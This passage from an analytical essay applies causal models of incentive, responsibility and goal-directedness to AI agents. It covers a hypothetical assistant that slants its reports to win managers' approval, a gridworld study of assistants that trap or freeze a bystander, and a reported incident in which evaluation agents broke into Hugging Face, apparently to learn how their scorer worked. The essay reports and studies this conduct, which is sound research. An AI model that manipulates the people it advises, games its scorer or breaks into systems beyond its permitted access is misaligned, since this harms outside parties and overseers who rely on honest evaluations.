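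The combination of incentives and responsibility is least adequate for evaluating an institution. Suppose a company lets one assistant with a constant reward advise all its managers, and for a month every manager happens to be willing to approve. The assistant has no incentive to influence them and no responsibility for what they approved, but a change to its reward could alter most of the next month's decisions. The company would need to know the assistant's capacity, and also whether managers can check the reports, how much of a burden that would be, and whose interests the decisions affect. It could test the capacity in advance, which avoids March's complaint that people infer power from the outcomes they want to explain. The other questions would need a separate investigation.

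## Applying the measures to real AI agents

The advice example specifies its variables, probabilities and reward. Researchers studying a trained system must choose them, and a different choice can change whether the system counts as having an incentive or as having caused an outcome. Experiments can narrow these choices, and there is now some evidence from simulations, real conversations and one serious incident.

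### Choosing what to call the agent

Carey illustrates the problem for incentives with Q-learning, a standard way of training a system by trial and error. The system learns to estimate the reward that will follow each decision in each state, and then takes the decision with the highest estimate. In his example, which he credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, the system makes one decision that affects a future state, and that state affects the reward.

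If we treat the whole system as the agent and the reward as its utility, the future state lies on a path from the decision to the utility, so the diagram admits a control incentive on that state. If we instead treat only the part that compares scores as the agent, its utility is the score, which depends on the current state and the decision. No arrow runs from the future state to the score, so there is no control incentive on that state, although the physical system is the same.

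Suppose the assistant in the advice case is a Q-learner that has learned that slanted reports get an average reward of 1 and neutral ones 0.4. If we replace the manager's decision with the one that would follow a neutral report, the expected reward falls from 1 to 0.4. The score for slanting stays at 1, because the system computed it before the manager read anything. The whole learner therefore has a control incentive on the manager's decision, while the part that compares scores has only an impact incentive. The manager receives the same slanted reports under either description, and Carey warns that an influence described as a side effect may still be finely tuned to the reward.

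### Choosing which events to record

Responsibility also depends on the model. In the rock-throwing case, Billy's throw is a cause in the three-variable model but not in the one that records whose rock hit. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) and *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) both compare the two models, and *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) still relies on the second. Halpern also mentions a shorter repair, in which the shattering variable takes three values (intact, broken by Suzy's rock, or broken by Billy's). Removing Suzy's throw then changes the value, but removing Billy's does not. This works, but it changes the question from whether the bottle broke to which rock broke it.

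For AI agents, the available variables are often those the developer chose to log. For example, two assistants might send slanted reports to an unwilling manager, who reads one, is persuaded to approve, and never opens the other. If the log shows only the two reports and the approval, each assistant has degree of responsibility 1/2. If it also shows which report the manager opened, the assistant that wrote it has degree 1 and the other has 0. Logging less therefore tends to spread responsibility over more agents.

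The fuller log clearly leads to a better answer here, so the choice of model isn't arbitrary. But an investigator who has only the shorter log may have no way to tell that it leaves out something important.

### Finding agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental way to decide what the agent is. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

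Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it tries to go right, and 0.3 if it tries to go left. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse will start going left once it has had time to learn this.

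As in the model of Nagel's preferences, each variable has a second node for its mechanism. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and records which mechanisms adapt. Two further tests sort the variables:

- To find out whether the mouse values its position for its own sake, we make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, so position was only a means. It does adapt to changes in where the cheese is, even though getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so the cheese is a utility.
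- To check that the movement is a decision, we remove all its effects. If the mouse's rule stops adapting, the rule was adapting for the sake of those effects.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. They also apply it to the actor-critic architecture, where a diagram that models only the critic as an agent wrongly shows no incentive to control the state or the reward. The critic adapts to changes in how the state behaves, while the actor adapts only to the critic's scores. The correct diagram therefore has two agents, so the single-decision criterion does not apply to it. If we group the two as one agent, the criterion does apply, and it shows an incentive to control both the state and the reward. The experiment shows that the system as a whole adapts, but the modeller still chooses how many agents to divide it into.

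The method also casts doubt on the analysis of the recommender that is rewarded for predicted clicks. Suppose the developers trained the click predictor on past users. If users began to react differently to recommended posts, the predictions would change, and the recommender would adapt to the new predictions. Kenton and colleagues read this as goal-directed influence on users, although the diagram shows no path through users' influenced opinions. They conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only when no mechanisms adapt except those behind the agents' decisions. This is a serious restriction because developers often train one part of a system on data about another part or about its users.

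### What the experiments leave open

A trained system whose parameters no longer change is generally not an agent by this definition. Kenton and colleagues compare it to a thermostat, which would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room. The designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat and its design process together form an agent. Similarly, the agent in most reinforcement learning is the training process together with the policy it produces.

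Suppose that in the advice case, managers learn to reject every slanted report after the assistant's training ends. The frozen assistant keeps slanting its reports, so the approval rate is 0 instead of the 0.4 that neutral reports would bring. Oddly, the assistant is not an agent under the definition, even though it still determines what 40 per cent of managers decide. Some trained systems can adapt without retraining, as GPT-4 did when it changed its advice in Ward and colleagues' tests. For a system that can't, it seems better to attribute the power to whoever can retrain it.

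Someone must choose the variables before the procedure can sort them. If the model omits the assistant's reward, the procedure will label the manager's decision as what the assistant values. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the modeller must also specify by hand which variables are mechanisms, and that the procedure gives only a yes-or-no result. Carey likewise thinks that the result is still sensitive to modelling choices, now through the choice of which variables to label as mechanisms.

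A different problem is that the procedure can't distinguish agents that share a utility. If a robot and a human both want exactly what the human wants, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error to fix in later work. Until someone fixes it, the procedure can't be used to determine whether a perfectly loyal assistant has power over its manager.

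Finally, the system must be able to learn about each change of mechanism. For a large model, that may require another training run, so most of these experiments will remain thought experiments.

### Systems that are not optimal for their objective

One of the five assumptions is that every agent responds optimally to every change. The definition of a control incentive also refers only to optimal policies, but few trained systems are optimal for the objective their developers stated.

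Part of the theory still holds, because a missing path rules out gains through a person's choices for every policy, good or bad. We can infer less from an incentive that is present. The assistant may not act on it now, though further training would probably reinforce behavior that does. The worst case is a system that has learned a different objective, like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level. A diagram containing the stated reward then has the wrong utility node, and a missing path to that node rules out very little.

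MacDermott and colleagues measure how far a system pursues a goal without assuming that it does so well. They begin with a candidate utility function. For each level of expected utility that a policy could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it, which avoids attributing any unnecessary pattern to the agent. They then find which of these policies best predicts the observed behaviour. The score is how much better that prediction is than a uniform guess, using natural logarithms:

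goal-directedness = the largest value of E[log(predicted probability of the decision) − log(1 / number of options)].

A mouse that always heads towards visible cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. One that does so 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

In the advice case, the measure can help distinguish two possible goals. Suppose the assistant sees the manager's inclination and slants its report only for unwilling managers. If it is pursuing approval, we can predict the slanting for the 60 per cent who are unwilling, but have to guess for the rest, who approve after either report. The score is 0.6 × 0.69 = 0.42. If it is pursuing engagement, it should have the same reason to slant its report for every manager. The best prediction is then a 60 per cent chance of slanting each time, which scores only 0.02, so approval is clearly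 the better explanation.

The measure has limits for studying power. An assistant that pursued rejection would also score 0.42 for approval, because MacDermott and colleagues count doing as badly as possible at a goal as strong evidence that performance on it was no accident. They suggest adding a minus sign in such cases. If managers read only half the reports, the score for approval would still be 0.42, although the assistant's capacity would fall from 0.6 to 0.3. So the measure gives a degree where an incentive is only present or absent, but that degree is separate from how much the assistant can change.

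### An assistant that gets in a bystander's way

Some experiments measure effects on people's control directly. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant helping one user while a bystander pursued separate goals. The three moved around a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. The assistant learned by trial and error, while the user and bystander followed fixed route-planning rules.

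The study's central quantity is empowerment, the mutual information between a person's actions and where they end up a few steps later. Empowerment is 2 bits if four equally likely actions lead to four different squares, and 0 if they all lead to the same square. The assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over an episode, with later steps discounted, is lower than it would be with an assistant that acted at random.

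Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. They trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Serves the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
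| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Neither objective included the bystander. The choice of objective made a statistically significant difference only in the last two rows, where the assistant was most capable. In sampled episodes, assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on top of it. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there and moving the box brought no benefit.

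The study measures the bystander's capacity, not the assistant's. Both assistants in the last row could freeze the bystander at any time, so by the standards of Morriss or Goldman they had the same power. The gap between 27 and 96 per cent comes from how they used that power.

Yang and colleagues use incentives only to explain their results. They suggest that the assistant serving an inferred goal froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with inferring what the user wanted. The other assistant had less reason to intervene because it assumed that the bystander moved at random when it computed the user's empowerment. This explanation is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis. Researchers could check it with Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, by guaranteeing that the bystander stays out of the way and seeing whether the freezing stops. The study doesn't measure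 degrees of responsibility for particular outcomes either, although its comparison of the assistant with a random one resembles the one used for blameworthiness.

I would not treat the percentages as an estimate of how often assistants harm bystanders in general.

The layout generator was designed to start the user in a spot where boxes could trap them, and any loss of empowerment counted, however small. Leaving a box in a trapped bystander's way also counts as disempowerment, because the baseline is a random assistant, which sometimes moves the box by accident. It would not count if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing.

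The estimate also differs from the definition because the sampling procedure has everyone, including the assistant, move at random after the bystander's first action. The estimate detects when a bystander's options are already restricted, but it can miss an assistant that is ready to block whatever the bystander tries next. The capacity view was meant to include this kind of unused power.

To remedy this, Yang and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 110 further layouts, and the original objective had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. It also gives the assistant a reason to manage the bystander's options, the side effect Carey noticed with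 impact measures.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Claude is an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. They used a tool that classifies and summarises conversations without showing them to researchers. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

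On this account, disempowerment concerns "outcomes, not capacities". For example, someone who wants to protect a forest is short of time and asks an AI to draft a public comment. The draft misstates the person's position, and the person sends it. They could have written an accurate comment themselves, so they have lost no capacity, but they are still disempowered. Conversely, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation has lost a skill without being disempowered.

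A transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe form was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which they found in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations they sampled. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In a few cases they found signs of actual harm, such as users who sent messages the assistant had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

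"Potential" here describes what a particular conversation might lead to, while capacity, as used in the advice case, covers what the assistant could bring about if it had different aims. An assistant with great influence over its users could therefore score close to zero on potential just by giving good advice.

The ratings also don't measure responsibility, which depends on what the user would have believed or done without the assistant. A user who was already convinced of a conspiracy before the assistant agreed is like the willing manager, and the assistant's degree of responsibility for the belief might be 1/2, or 0 if its agreement had no effect. The transcript may look much the same in all these cases. The study measures something closer to the risk of a bad outcome, without estimating how much of it to attribute to the assistant.

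Sharma and colleagues' evidence on incentives is indirect but perhaps more important. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were rated positively more often than the baseline. Developers often use human ratings in training, so an assistant's reply may affect its reward through the user's beliefs. In Oberman's model of advice, a reward for approval can make it worthwhile to build reliance. Sharma and colleagues also found that a model trained to score replies for being helpful, honest and harmless sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score. These findings do not show that ratings caused the behaviour they observed. The rate of moderate or severe potential in user feedback rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but they note that the kinds of people giving feedback may also have changed.

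### Seven hundred agents and one developer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. OpenAI described the events in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). METR thought the main motive was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers.

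METR's finding concerns intention. If knowing how the scorer worked could raise an agent's score, there was a path from the agent's actions through Hugging Face's systems to its reward. A diagram of the evaluation that included only the intended task would have omitted that path and wrongly ruled out the incentive.

Each participant's degree of responsibility depends on how many participants the breach needed as well as how many took part. If it needed m of the 700 interchangeable participants, 700 − m would have to drop out before the breach depended on every one that remained, so each has degree of responsibility 1/(701 − m). This degree is 1/700 if any one agent would have been enough and 1 if all 700 were needed.

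| Participants the breach needed | Each participant's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/700 |
| 350 | 1/351 |
| 690 | 1/11 |
| 700 | 1 |

The agents may not have been interchangeable. If ten of them did things that nobody else could do, and any one of the other 690 could have done the rest, each of the ten has degree 1 and each of the others has 1/690. If a warning from any one of the agents that stayed out would have stopped the attack, each one's silence has degree 1, far more than a participant's 1/700 if one attacker was enough. As with the hundred doctors, we have to judge what each agent ought to have done.

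One could try to find m by rerunning the evaluation in a sealed copy with fewer agents, but the rerun would have to prevent other agents from replacing those removed to match Chockler and Halpern's definition. If another agent stepped in whenever one was removed, the breach would still happen, and every participant would look unnecessary. The definition lets us keep the replacements inactive, as they actually were, so each participant could still have degree 1.

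OpenAI's decision to run the evaluation has degree 1, however many agents the breach needed, because these agents would not have attacked without it. Degrees are not shares, but we can calculate shares with the Shapley value by treating OpenAI and the 700 agents as 701 contributors. If one agent is enough, OpenAI's contribution is decisive in every order except those in which it comes first, so its share is 700/701, or about 99.9 per cent. If all 700 are needed, only the last contributor in each order is decisive, so OpenAI's share is 1/701, or about 0.1 per cent.

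It seems wrong for the developer's share to fall so far because the attack needed more of its own agents. The calculation wrongly treats the agents as independent parties that might have taken part without OpenAI. If we treat them as the means by which OpenAI's decision had effects, the whole outcome is attributable to that decision. Hart and Honoré's legal rule would wrongly clear the developer if we counted the agents' acts as deliberate acts by later parties, even though the developer chose the agents, their task and their safeguards.

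How much to blame OpenAI is a separate question, which depends on what it should have expected and what else it could have done. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer would have put the risk of such a breach at 5 per cent with the safeguards in place and 1 per cent with stricter ones. If both cost the same, OpenAI's degree of blameworthiness would be 0.04, the difference between the two risks, although its degree of responsibility is 1. If the stricter safeguards were expensive, its blameworthiness would be lower, depending on how far we accept expense as an excuse. An argument about OpenAI's share of the blame should therefore mostly be about those two probabilities and the cost of reducing the risk, which the number of agents that joined in does little to help us estimate.
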